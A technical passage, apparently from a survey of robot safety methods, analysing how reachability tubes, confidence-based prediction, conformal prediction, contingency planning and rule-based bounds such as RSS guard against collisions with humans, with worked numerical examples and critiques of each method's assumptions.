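A negative distance means the cars overlapped. Committing after 0.33 seconds led to collisions unless the initial belief was correct. Waiting for the computed time kept the average distance positive and still brought the car closer to its goal than guarding against both throughout. However, the closest distance varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of about 0.8 to 0.9 metres, so some runs may have had collisions even though the averages were positive.

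To compute the waiting time, Bajcsy and colleagues assumed that the driver had one goal and never took an action whose probability, given that goal, was below 0.27. The analysis doesn't cover a driver who sets off straight ahead and turns left after the robot has committed, for the same reason that it doesn't cover the driver who suddenly accelerates.

### When the predicted set misses the person

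Even without a sudden change, the restricted bounds can leave out things the person is likely to do. Bansal and colleagues give a condition that prevents this for their belief-based forward sets. Let $\lambda^*$ be the person's true goal, and let $z$ combine the person's position with the robot's belief. The condition is that

$$P(u_H \mid x_H; \lambda^*) \ge \delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad P(u_H \mid z) \ge \delta \qquad \text{for every } u_H.$$

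If every action that is likely enough for someone with the true goal is also likely enough under the robot's belief, the predicted set contains every position the person can reach through such actions. The robot doesn't need accurate probabilities, as long as it puts those actions above the cut-off.

This is harder than it looks. In the earlier example, a person has one possible goal 45 degrees to the left and another 45 degrees to the right, and their heading varies with a standard deviation of 45 degrees. If they are walking to the right-hand goal and the cut-off $\delta$ is 0.1, headings of up to 126 degrees to the right of straight ahead are above the cut-off. But the robot averages over both goals, and the left-hand goal adds almost nothing to the probability of a sharp right turn.

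| Robot's belief in the true goal | Sharpest right turn the robot allows for |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 71° |
| 0.5 | 107° |
| 1 | 126° |

With these distributions and this cut-off, the robot meets the condition in full only if it is certain of the true goal. It could instead multiply its cut-off by its belief in the true goal, because an action's averaged probability is at least that belief times the action's probability under the true goal. But the robot doesn't know which goal is true, and guarding against a very unlikely one would require it to allow for almost every action. For predictions several steps long, the condition must also keep holding as the predicted belief changes.

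The condition can fail completely when the person's goal is missing from the model. If the person turns back for a forgotten bag, for example, their heading is three standard deviations from the direction of either known goal. The model assigns that heading a density of about 0.006 per radian, far below the cut-off.

Even when the condition holds, the bounds leave out the person's less likely actions. With these figures, someone walking to a known goal takes a heading that falls below the cut-off 7 percent of the time. If the headings are independent, the person has a 52 percent chance of taking at least one such step in ten. A single such step will often leave them inside the predicted set, but the condition no longer guarantees it.

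### Probabilities that nobody has checked

The cut-offs are design choices. Bansal and colleagues used 0.3 for the straight walker, while Bajcsy and colleagues used 0.27 for the driver at the junction and 0.15 for a person crossing a living room. None of these values comes with a calculation linking it to a collision rate. A cut-off on a probability density also depends on the units, since 0.3 per radian is about 0.005 per degree.

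One of the two factors in Li and colleagues' probabilistic guarantee, the probability of the driving mode, isn't based on how often drivers behave that way, so the guarantee is less precise than it looks. If an action lies inside only one mode's rectangle, that mode gets a probability of 100 percent. If it lies inside several, each mode's weight is one divided by the action's distance from the nearest edge of that mode's rectangle. Taken literally, this formula favours the wrong modes. If an action is 0.1 units inside one rectangle and 0.3 units inside another, the first mode gets a probability of 75 percent, although the action lies deeper inside the second rectangle.

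The confidence $\beta$ has a similar weakness, because estimating it doesn't ensure that forecasts are calibrated. A forecast is *calibrated* if events that it gives a 1 percent probability happen about 1 percent of the time. Bayes' rule assumes that one of the candidate values of $\beta$ is correct and finds which fits best, but a person may behave in a way that fits none of them.

Suppose a robot's model allows a person to step towards a goal, sideways or back, and the person always steps sideways while browsing a shelf. The best fit is $\beta = 0$, which makes all three steps equally likely. The probability of five sideways steps in a row is then $(1/3)^5$, or 0.4 percent. A robot with a 1 percent limit on collision probability could therefore plan to be exactly where the person will be five steps later, even with no confidence in its model.

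Learned predictors have a further problem if the robot expresses low confidence by widening the network's own predictions, because the widening helps less the more overconfident the network is. In *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, the action bounds at the lowest confidence extend 0.54 of the network's predicted standard deviation to either side of the mean. If the network predicts that a car will stay still and gives its acceleration a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second squared, the widest bounds are about ±0.05, far too narrow to include a driver who pulls away at 1 metre per second squared.

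Researchers could check calibration by counting how often people enter places that the robot had assigned a low probability. The quadcopter, roundabout and stop-sign studies instead measured collisions, distances, delays or overrides.

### Risk at one moment and over a whole path

The 2018 quadcopter planner rejected any point with a collision probability above 1 percent. What the designers actually wanted to limit was the probability of a collision anywhere along the path. If $C_\tau$ is a collision at time $\tau$, that probability is

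$$P_{\text{path}} = 1 - \prod_{\tau} P(\text{not } C_\tau \mid \text{no earlier collision}).$$

Calculating the overall collision probability exactly requires the probability of every route the person might take, which was too slow to do in flight. Multiplying the probabilities for each moment would unrealistically treat them as independent, because someone near the robot now will probably still be near it a moment later. Fisac and colleagues therefore used the largest collision probability at any single moment, $\max_\tau P(C_\tau)$, which they acknowledge errs "on the side of optimism".

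The probability of a collision over the whole flight lies between the largest probability at any single moment checked and the sum of the probabilities at all of them. The quadcopter needs about 15 seconds to cross the room. If the planner checked the risk twice a second and found 1 percent each time, the risk for the whole crossing could be anywhere from 1 to 30 percent.

The approximation is accurate when the same event causes all the risk, as when the quadcopter hovers beside one route that the person might take. It is least accurate when the quadcopter crosses several alternative routes in turn. Someone who goes left at a junction cannot also go right, so the total risk is the sum of the risks from the two routes, but the planner counts only the larger one.

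### Errors in the tube itself

Some systems also approximate the tube they look up. Nakamura and Bansal trained their network on the Hamilton-Jacobi equation but reported no limit on how far its value function might be from the true one. Nearly satisfying the equation at the training points doesn't guarantee such a limit, because the value at one state depends on everything that could follow it.

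In the braking example, an error in the value function moves the edge of the unsafe set by the same number of metres. Suppose the robot uses the correct full bounds, but its network overestimates the value by half a metre. It then treats a gap of 24.5 metres as just safe when it needs 25, and a worst-case driver can hit it at 1.4 metres per second.

Nakamura and Bansal also linearly interpolated the driver's action bounds between the start and end of the three seconds. If the predicted behaviour is to hold speed, brake hard and then hold speed again, the bounds can leave out the braking.

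### Whether replanning helps

The main reply to these objections is that the robot keeps replanning. Fisac and colleagues argue that it does not have to commit to a path that once looked safe, because it will correct the path as the estimated risk rises. This answers the shelf example well. The robot may underestimate the danger five steps ahead, but when the person is one step away, the predicted probability has risen to 33 percent.

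Replanning works only if the robot can still escape when the danger becomes visible. The quadcopter has to move about 21 centimetres sideways to avoid someone walking straight at it, which takes 0.85 seconds at its top speed along one axis. If the person turns towards it from more than about 1.1 metres away and then keeps walking straight, the quadcopter can get clear, provided it notices at once. If the person is closer than that when they turn, the quadcopter may not get clear in time.

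In the driver example, no control can prevent the collision once the driver accelerates at 6 metres per second squared, so the robot will crash even if it replans a thousand times a second. Faster replanning also doesn't speed up recognition unless the robot gets new evidence, and observing the same movement more often gives less new evidence per observation. The robot in Lu and colleagues' 2026 trials had near misses even though it replanned 10 to 30 times a second.

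### Whether returning to the full bounds helps

The robot can return to the full worst-case tube when the human model stops fitting, as Tian and colleagues intend, but this can come too late to prevent a collision. In the driver example, suppose the robot switches the instant the driver accelerates. The gap is then 10 metres, and the full tube includes every gap under 25 metres, so the robot is already deep inside it. The filter can only brake fully, which still leads to a collision at 7.7 metres per second.

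Returning to the full bounds guarantees safety only if the state is still outside the full tube when the robot switches. In those states, a worst-case filter would not have overridden the robot's planner anyway. In the extra states that the narrower bounds allowed, a worst-case human can still force a collision after the switch.

Any delay in recognition makes this worse. If the robot holds its speed for $\tau$ seconds after the driver starts to accelerate, the gap at the moment of the change must have been more than

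$$25 + 40\tau + 12\tau^2 \text{ metres}.$$

With a delay of half a second, the filter needs 48 metres. A filter that had used the full bounds all along would have needed only 25 metres, because it starts braking at the edge of the full tube without first having to recognise a change in behaviour.

Tian and colleagues' method is slow to respond to sudden changes because it compares the model with the driver's last two seconds of motion. Half a second after a change, three quarters of that motion is from before it. Their simulations didn't test this delay, since the unmodelled driver kept the same controls from the start and the robot could lose confidence in the model while the cars were still far apart. The stop sign case didn't test it either, because the other car set off early enough for the robot to stop.

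The 2017 framework includes a similar safeguard, which Fisac and colleagues tested on a quadcopter that was learning to fly up and down close to the ground. When they switched on a fan it had never encountered, the quadcopter detected that its disturbance bounds were wrong and retreated from the affected area. Without this check, it could hit the ground even while following its safety controller. The quadcopter could escape because the fan disturbed the air in only one place, whereas an accelerating driver keeps approaching as the robot backs away.

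## Can a guarantee be restored without returning to the full worst case?

If a person may switch to any physically possible action without notice, the robot is guaranteed to be safe only outside the full worst-case tube. A less cautious method must assume more about people or give a weaker guarantee against collisions. Researchers have tried four approaches: including the robot's learning in the game, sizing the guarded region from past prediction errors, keeping an escape manoeuvre available for unlikely behaviour, and taking the human's action bounds from traffic rules.

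### A human who tries to mislead the robot

Most methods that restrict the action bounds compute the tube as if the robot will learn nothing more before the horizon ends. *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lets the robot's belief change during the game and lets the human try to manipulate it.

As in the belief-based forward sets, the state $z = (x, b)$ combines the physical situation $x$ with the robot's belief $b$, here a probability for each *type* of person. In their main example, a robot car doesn't know whether someone crossing the road is a pedestrian or is riding a Segway, a self-balancing scooter. Each type $\theta$ has its own action bounds $U_\theta$, and the robot guards against every type with a probability of at least $\epsilon$:

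$$\hat U_H(z) = \bigcup_{\theta\,:\,b(\theta)\ge\epsilon} U_\theta(x).$$

Leaving out the goal that the robot also has to reach, the value function satisfies

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\,l(x),\ \max_{u_R}\min_{u_H\in\hat U_H(z)} V\big(F(z,u_R,u_H)\big)\Big\},$$

where $F$ gives both the next physical state and the next belief. The human can therefore choose an ambiguous movement now to gain freedom later, and the robot can move in a way that makes the human give their type away. In one simulation, the human alternated between pedestrian and Segway movements. The car steered left, which drew the human across and exposed them as a pedestrian. It then passed on the right, because a pedestrian could not get back in time.

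If $V(z) \ge 0$ and every human action lies in $\hat U_H(z)$, the robot has a strategy that avoids a collision. Hu and colleagues call the second condition the *inference hypothesis*. Under it, nobody acts like a Segway rider unless the robot already gives that type a probability of at least $\epsilon$. Setting $\epsilon$ to zero brings back the full worst case, so the method is less conservative only because it assumes that some warning precedes dangerous behaviour.

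This is a strong assumption even in their own example. The pedestrian moves up or down the map at up to 2 metres per second, and the rider moves down at up to 8. For each type, the robot scores the observed velocity with a normal distribution centred on the middle of that type's range, which is 0 for the pedestrian and 4 metres per second downwards for the rider. If the two distributions have the same spread, a rider moving down at 2 metres per second fits both types equally well, so the observation doesn't change the robot's belief.

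Suppose the robot has dropped the rider from its bounds. Every speed it still allows for is at least as likely for a pedestrian as for a rider. Without sensor noise, no allowed movement can raise the rider's probability, so in the game the rider never returns to the bounds. A real rider who accelerates to 8 metres per second does make the robot restore the rider, but the guarantee had excluded that action.

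The team ran 1,000 simulated crossings for each combination of planner and opponent. One planner accounted only for the most likely opponent type. A contingency planner accounted for all types above the threshold, but not for the possibility that a dropped type could return. A failure means a collision or leaving the road.

| Solution and opponent | Most likely type only | Contingency planner | All types, always | Deception Game |
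|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, hypothesis holds | 11% | 3.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Exact, hypothesis broken | 16.4% | 3.7% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Learned, hypothesis holds | 40.7% | 31.2% | 22.3% | 5.7% |
| Learned, hypothesis broken | 62.5% | 51.3% | 8.1% | 36.4% |
| Learned, person walks to a goal | 10.3% | 6% | 5.2% | 0.5% |

The exact five-dimensional solutions agree with the theory. When the hypothesis held, the Deception Game policy had no failures and took 4.7 seconds on average, compared with 6.3 seconds for a policy that guarded against all types. When the opponent could also act like types whose probability was as low as 5 percent, the Deception Game policy failed in 3.3 percent of runs.

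The larger version has 18 dimensions, so the Deception Game approximated the solution with reinforcement learning and lost the formal guarantee. The fully cautious policy, which guarded against every type, did badly here too, failing often and completing only 15 percent of runs against the opponent that respected the hypothesis. Part of the Deception Game's advantage may therefore come from being easier to learn. When the opponent broke the hypothesis, however, the Deception Game's policy failed more than four times as often as the fully cautious one.

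In a test at one recorded junction, small deviations from the expected driving could sharply change a neural trajectory predictor's forecast within a short time, so an opponent could manipulate the robot's belief with very little effort.

### Measuring how wrong predictions are

The threshold $\epsilon$ is a designer's judgement about how reliable the robot's inference is. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that replaces such judgements with measured errors. Take $k$ past cases, run the robot's predictor on each and sort the errors from smallest to largest. For an allowed miss rate $\alpha$, the robot draws a region around its next prediction whose radius is the $p$-th smallest error, with

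$$p = \lceil (k+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

Suppose a robot has predicted pedestrians' positions one second ahead in 19 recorded crossings, and its largest error was 0.6 metres. For $\alpha = 0.05$ the rule gives $p = 19$, so the radius is the nineteenth smallest error, 0.6 metres. The next error is equally likely to take any of the 20 possible ranks, so it has a 5 percent chance of being the largest and exceeding the radius. With only 18 crossings, $p$ is still 19, but there is no nineteenth error, so the only valid radius is infinite. Nineteen crossings are therefore the fewest that allow 95 percent coverage with a finite radius. With 99 crossings, the robot can ignore the four largest errors.

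The method works for any predictor, though a poor one needs larger regions. But its 95 percent coverage is an average over both calibration samples and people. With a sample of 19 crossings, there is a 14 percent chance that the true coverage is below 90 percent. A designer who wants to be 95 percent sure of at least 95 percent coverage needs 59 crossings, even when using the largest error. And if 4 percent of pedestrians run, a region that contains every walker but no runner still has 96 percent coverage.

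In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) built such regions into a planner that keeps recomputing its path. To cover all $T$ steps of a journey together, they divided the allowed miss rate by $T$. A 5 percent miss rate over 20 steps allows only 0.25 percent per step, which requires at least 399 recorded walks. They had 2,000 from a crowd simulator, and 498 of 500 new walks stayed inside every region.

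They also simulated a car crossing a junction among four pedestrians, and the car came too close in one of 100 runs. The journey lasted 60 steps, but they had limited data and calibrated for only 30. By the same arithmetic, the regions guarantee only 90 percent over the full journey. The team also made two changes that the proof does not cover. They used the smallest radius they had found for each look-ahead time, and they allowed the planner to relax the distance constraint when necessary.

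The same approach can calibrate other parts of the system. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) applies it to the predicted positions of a person's joints, estimated from camera images, and passes the resulting sets to a safety shield.

### A robot that changes what it measured

The rank argument requires the old and new cases to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the cases is equally likely. Crossings recorded at noon may not be exchangeable with a crossing at midnight. Rahaman (2026) warns in *When Environments Shift* that the guarantee fails when the environment changes between calibration and use. Rahaman's remedy, tested in a pedestrian simulator, is to plan with a generative model of the environment and enlarge the regions to allow for the model's errors.

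A robot can also cause the change. Suppose engineers record pedestrians near a slow car. The prediction errors are small, so the car is given a smaller region to avoid and drives faster and closer to people. Pedestrians then react differently, and the recorded errors no longer describe them. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, call this *endogenous distribution shift* and derive conditions under which repeated recalibration converges. Lindemann and colleagues had avoided the problem by assuming that the robot doesn't affect the pedestrians.

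Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, keep a guarantee by limiting how quickly the robot changes its plan. The robot starts with a radius large enough to be valid and runs the same plan many times. It then calculates the radius $q$ that would have sufficed. Let $\kappa$ be the most that people's paths can shift, in metres, when the radius changes by one metre. The next radius must satisfy

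$$r_{\text{new}} \ge q + \kappa\,|r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}}|.$$

When $q$ is smaller than the old radius, the smallest solution is

$$r_{\text{new}} = \frac{q + \kappa\, r_{\text{old}}}{1+\kappa}.$$

If the old radius is 2 metres, $q = 0.8$ and $\kappa = 0.5$, the robot may shrink the radius to 1.2 metres but not straight to 0.8. The extra 0.4 metres covers the largest change in people's behaviour that the new plan could cause.

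In a simulated encounter between a car and a pedestrian who drifted away from it, this rule reduced the radius to about 0.78 and kept coverage at the 90 percent target. A radius calibrated once and kept at 0.54 had almost no coverage. Recalibrating without the allowance for people's reactions also brought coverage close to zero in the early rounds, but coverage later recovered.

The method assumes that people's paths change gradually with the robot's behaviour. A pedestrian deciding whether to cross doesn't fit this assumption well, because a slightly slower car can change the decision from waiting to walking. The method also needs a valid starting radius, which may have to be close to the worst case. It needs a lot of data as well. The car study used 1,000 runs per round, each with a plan that the car fixed in advance.

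In a second study with quadcopters, there were no collisions even under the simpler rules, because the other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions. That study set $\kappa$ to 0.6, but the proof that the radius converges requires $\kappa$ to be below one third.

### Adaptive coverage and reachable sets

Another option is to adjust the region after every observation. Muthali, Shen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Multi-Agent Reachability Calibration with Conformal Prediction* by adjusting the action bounds for forward reachable tubes. They started from the acceleration and turn rate that Trajectron++ predicted for each car and estimated an interval for the error. A calibration parameter then widens the interval after each miss and narrows it slightly after each hit. With a target miss rate of 5 percent, one miss moves the parameter 19 times as far as one hit.

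Misses and hits can balance only if about one observation in 20 is a miss, so the long-run miss rate approaches 5 percent however people behave. This guarantee doesn't require exchangeability, but it is weaker. It can hold even if a driver is predictable for 19 minutes and all the misses occur in the twentieth. Muthali and colleagues restate the result as a probability for each individual prediction, which doesn't follow from a long-run average. The interval also widens only after a miss, when it may be too late to brake.

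The calibrated tubes were compared with those of Nakamura and Bansal on 100 nuScenes scenes, using the three nearest cars. Both methods aimed to contain all three cars 95 percent of the time. Nakamura and Bansal's intervals did so 82 to 93 percent of the time, depending on how far ahead they predicted. The calibrated ones did so at least 96 percent of the time, with smaller sets. This is direct evidence that the uncalibrated intervals can miss their stated coverage.

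Calibration makes the coverage reliable, but forward tubes remain conservative. The calibrated sets averaged 39 square metres half a second ahead and 3,713 square metres, about half a football pitch, three seconds ahead. In 200 scenes from the Waymo dataset, where the other cars replayed their recorded movements, the robot had no collisions. However, over the three seconds it planned, it covered on average only 54 percent of the distance to the point the recorded driver reached.

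### Keeping an escape open

Suppose a robot car is travelling at 10 metres per second towards a crossing 20 metres ahead, where a pedestrian will probably wait but might step out. Full braking at 8 metres per second squared takes 6.25 metres, so the car can hold its speed for almost 1.4 seconds and still stop before the crossing. *Contingency planning* prepares for both possibilities and uses this time to delay choosing between them.

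Paparusso, Kousik and colleagues (2024), in *ZAPP! Zonotope Agreement of Prediction and Planning for Continuous-Time Collision Avoidance*, state the general form. The planner finds a separate plan $u^y$ for each predicted way $y$ in which the encounter might develop, and requires all of them to begin identically:

$$\min_{\{u^y\}} \sum_y \gamma^y J(u^y) \quad\text{with}\quad u^a(\tau) = u^b(\tau)\ \text{ for all } \tau \le t_c.$$

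Here $\gamma^y$ is the probability of outcome $y$, $J$ is the cost of the plan and $t_c$ is the time until which the plans must agree. Each plan must also avoid collisions in its own outcome. The probabilities affect only the cost. If the pedestrian has a 1 percent chance of stepping out, that possibility barely affects the weight given to comfort or speed, but it restricts the shared opening of the plans as much as a 90 percent chance would.

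The robot can then escape every outcome on the list, provided that it recognises the real one by $t_c$. If the plan for the car in the example assumes recognition after one second, the car brakes from 10 metres away at 5 metres per second squared. If recognition takes 1.5 seconds, only 5 metres remain and the car would have to brake at 10 metres per second squared, which is more than its brakes can deliver.

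The collision check also has to cover the time between predictions. Predictors often work in half-second steps, and two cars closing at 20 metres per second get 10 metres nearer in that time, so the check could miss a collision between steps. Paparusso and colleagues fill these gaps with *zonotopes*, symmetrical polygons that enclose the cars' possible positions. They build the zonotopes from regions that contain a chosen share of the predictor's probability, so the escape is only as reliable as the predictor.

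Dropping unlikely outcomes makes the robot faster but less safe. In one Deception Game trial, the robot began with a 92 percent belief that a person would not cross the road. Under the contingency planner, the robot permanently discarded the other possibilities and hit the person after 6.7 seconds. Under the Deception Game policy, it avoided the person, even though the person's behavior also violated that policy's inference hypothesis.

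Contingency planning could protect the robot fully by keeping an escape from everything the person could physically do, but the ordinary worst-case filter already does this while overriding the robot's planner as little as possible. Contingency planning therefore allows the robot to do more than that filter does only if it leaves out some human actions.

### Checking the escape when a network computes it

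A robot that considers every possible outcome can still collide if it miscalculates its escape. When a neural network approximates the value function, a proven limit on the network's error restores the guarantee for the assumed action bounds. If the network's value $V_\theta$ is never more than $e$ away from the true value, every state with $V_\theta > e$ is safe. This margin may rule out some states that are also safe.

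*Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability* (Muenprasitivej and Aksaray, 2026) describes recent work that uses automated logic solvers to bound how badly a neural network violates the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. This bound yields a set guaranteed to contain the true reachable set, or one guaranteed to lie inside it. The method doesn't certify the controller the robot derives from the network.

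Their own method tests that controller by simulation. It draws $N$ starting states from a set that the network considers safe and counts the failures $k$. The set passes for a failure rate $\epsilon$ and an error probability $\beta$ if

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}\epsilon^i(1-\epsilon)^{N-i} \le \beta.$$

The left-hand side is the probability of seeing this few failures if the true failure rate were $\epsilon$. If no simulation fails, 270 simulations are enough to certify a failure rate below 5 percent with a one-in-a-million chance of error.

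Muenprasitivej and Aksaray used this test to give a wheeled robot a certified route back to a safe region while it explored among unknown obstacles. If a sensor failed or the battery ran low, the robot could abandon its task and follow the route. In 4,000 simulated maps, it never hit anything and twice failed to return within the eight-second limit. The certified sets covered about 78 percent of the true sets, and the robot could update them up to eight times as fast as with an exact solver.

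The obstacles were stationary, however, and the proof doesn't extend easily to people. It relies on simulating each escape without disturbances, then adding a margin for the furthest that any disturbance could push the robot off course. With the small disturbances in the study, the margin is about half a metre after eight seconds. A pedestrian walking at 1 metre per second could add 8 metres in that time, which brings back the full forward reachable set.

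Hu applied the same counting test to the 18-dimensional pedestrian and Segway example, so the certificate doesn't rely on the inference hypothesis. With 438 failures in 20,000 simulations, the test certified that the robot would stay safe in 97.34 percent of encounters. The person acted outside the inferred bounds in 475 runs, and 338 of those failed. Only 100 of the other 19,525 runs failed, so wrong inference was the main danger.

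Hu then trained a classifier to predict from the starting state whether the inference would hold. It rejected 4.67 percent of starting states. In those cases, the robot would use a more cautious filter or return control to a human driver. Among the starting states it accepted, 107 of 20,000 runs failed, and the certified safety level rose to 99.21 percent.

These figures apply to one simulated opponent with a fixed strategy. Hu argues that the opponent is a useful test because it had learned to exploit the robot, and that less aggressive people would probably cause fewer failures. That is plausible, but a person no more hostile than the opponent could still cause a crash by behaving in a way the opponent never tried.

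### Taking the bounds from rules

Drivers already know from traffic rules what to expect from each other. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, turned such expectations into formulas called *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS).

Their rule for following another car shows how it works. The car ahead travels at $v_f$ and may brake at up to $b_{\max}$. The robot car travels at $v_r$, may accelerate at up to $a$ during its response time $\rho$, and then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder. It must keep a distance of at least

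$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}},$$

or zero if the expression is negative. Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, the response time is half a second, and $a$, $b_{\min}$ and $b_{\max}$ are 2, 5 and 8 metres per second squared. The required distance is then 29 metres. If the car ahead could stop dead, it would be 54 metres.

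The sideways rule removes much more conservatism. In the earlier example of two cars passing 1.5 metres apart, the worst-case driver swerves straight across the gap, while RSS assumes that each car drifts only slightly before correcting. If each car accelerates sideways at 0.2 metres per second squared for half a second, then corrects at 0.8 metres per second squared, it moves about 3 centimetres towards the other, so the cars can pass.

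When the distance falls below the limit, RSS requires the car to respond, usually by braking or steering back. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always responds correctly never causes a collision under their definition of blame. If everyone responds correctly, no collisions happen. The guarantee therefore changes from "the robot will not collide" to "the robot will not cause a collision". It still holds if a robot brakes properly and a tailgating driver hits it from behind.

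Matthias Althoff and John Dolan applied traffic rules to forward reachable sets in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (2014), and tested the method on a real automated car. A car that can accelerate sideways at 6 metres per second squared could be 12 metres to either side after two seconds. If the prediction assumes the car stays in its lane, its possible positions form a strip a few metres wide. Later work by Althoff's group drops an assumption for any road user who has visibly broken it, so the reachable set widens for a driver who crosses the centre line.

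Someone still has to decide which assumptions are fair. IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard, lists the assumptions developers must at least consider about the *reasonably foreseeable* behaviour of other road users in common driving situations, such as how hard the car ahead might brake. It doesn't set their values, so two developers can follow the standard and still guard against different behaviour.

Hu and colleagues criticise both RSS and Althoff and Dolan's method for keeping their assumptions fixed instead of learning during an encounter. But fixed assumptions have advantages. A minute of gentle driving doesn't lead the robot to rule out hard acceleration, so the robot doesn't rely on an estimate of the driver that could fail at the worst moment. People can also inspect the rules in advance and argue about them.

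### When people break the rules

People break rules, however, and those most at risk are often the least predictable, such as children who run into the road or drunk drivers who cross the centre line. Dropping a rule from the model after someone breaks it can be too late to prevent a collision, just as returning to the full bounds can be.

Supporters can reply that rule-based bounds need not assume perfect behaviour. A designer can allow for speeding, give pedestrians wider bounds than cars and require extra care where parked vehicles block the view. RSS also requires a car to avoid a crash that someone else is causing, if it can do so without causing another. And a robot that guarded against every possible violation could hardly use a two-way road.

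This reply is convincing for the oncoming car but less so for the child. Suppose a robot passes parked cars at 10 metres per second and a child steps out 2 metres ahead. Even if the robot starts braking immediately, at 8 metres per second squared, it hits the child at 8.2 metres per second. To stop in time, it would have to be travelling at no more than 5.7 metres per second, or about 20 kilometres per hour. The designers can avoid this speed limit by treating the child's behaviour as unforeseeable, but then the guarantee counts as kept even if the robot hits the child.

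The premise matters more here than the mathematics, and society has to choose it. A promise not to cause collisions can be valid and still offer little protection to someone who makes a mistake. It is also harder to check than a collision rate, because someone must judge who was responsible for each crash.

| Repair | Premise | Kind of guarantee | Failure case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning inside the game | Each action fits a type of person that the robot still considers likely enough | No collision within the inferred bounds, if the solution is exact | Someone acts like a type that the robot has dropped |
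| Conformal prediction | New encounters resemble the recorded ones, or differ by a known amount | A stated coverage averaged over encounters, or over time for adaptive versions | The robot or a new setting changes how people behave, or a rare group falls outside the region |
| Contingency planning | The list of outcomes includes the real one, and the robot recognises it in time | An escape from every listed outcome | The person does something unlisted, or the robot recognises it too late |
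| Bounds fixed by rules | Other people keep to the assumed rules and physical limits | No collision that the robot causes | Someone breaks a rule when the robot is too close to escape |
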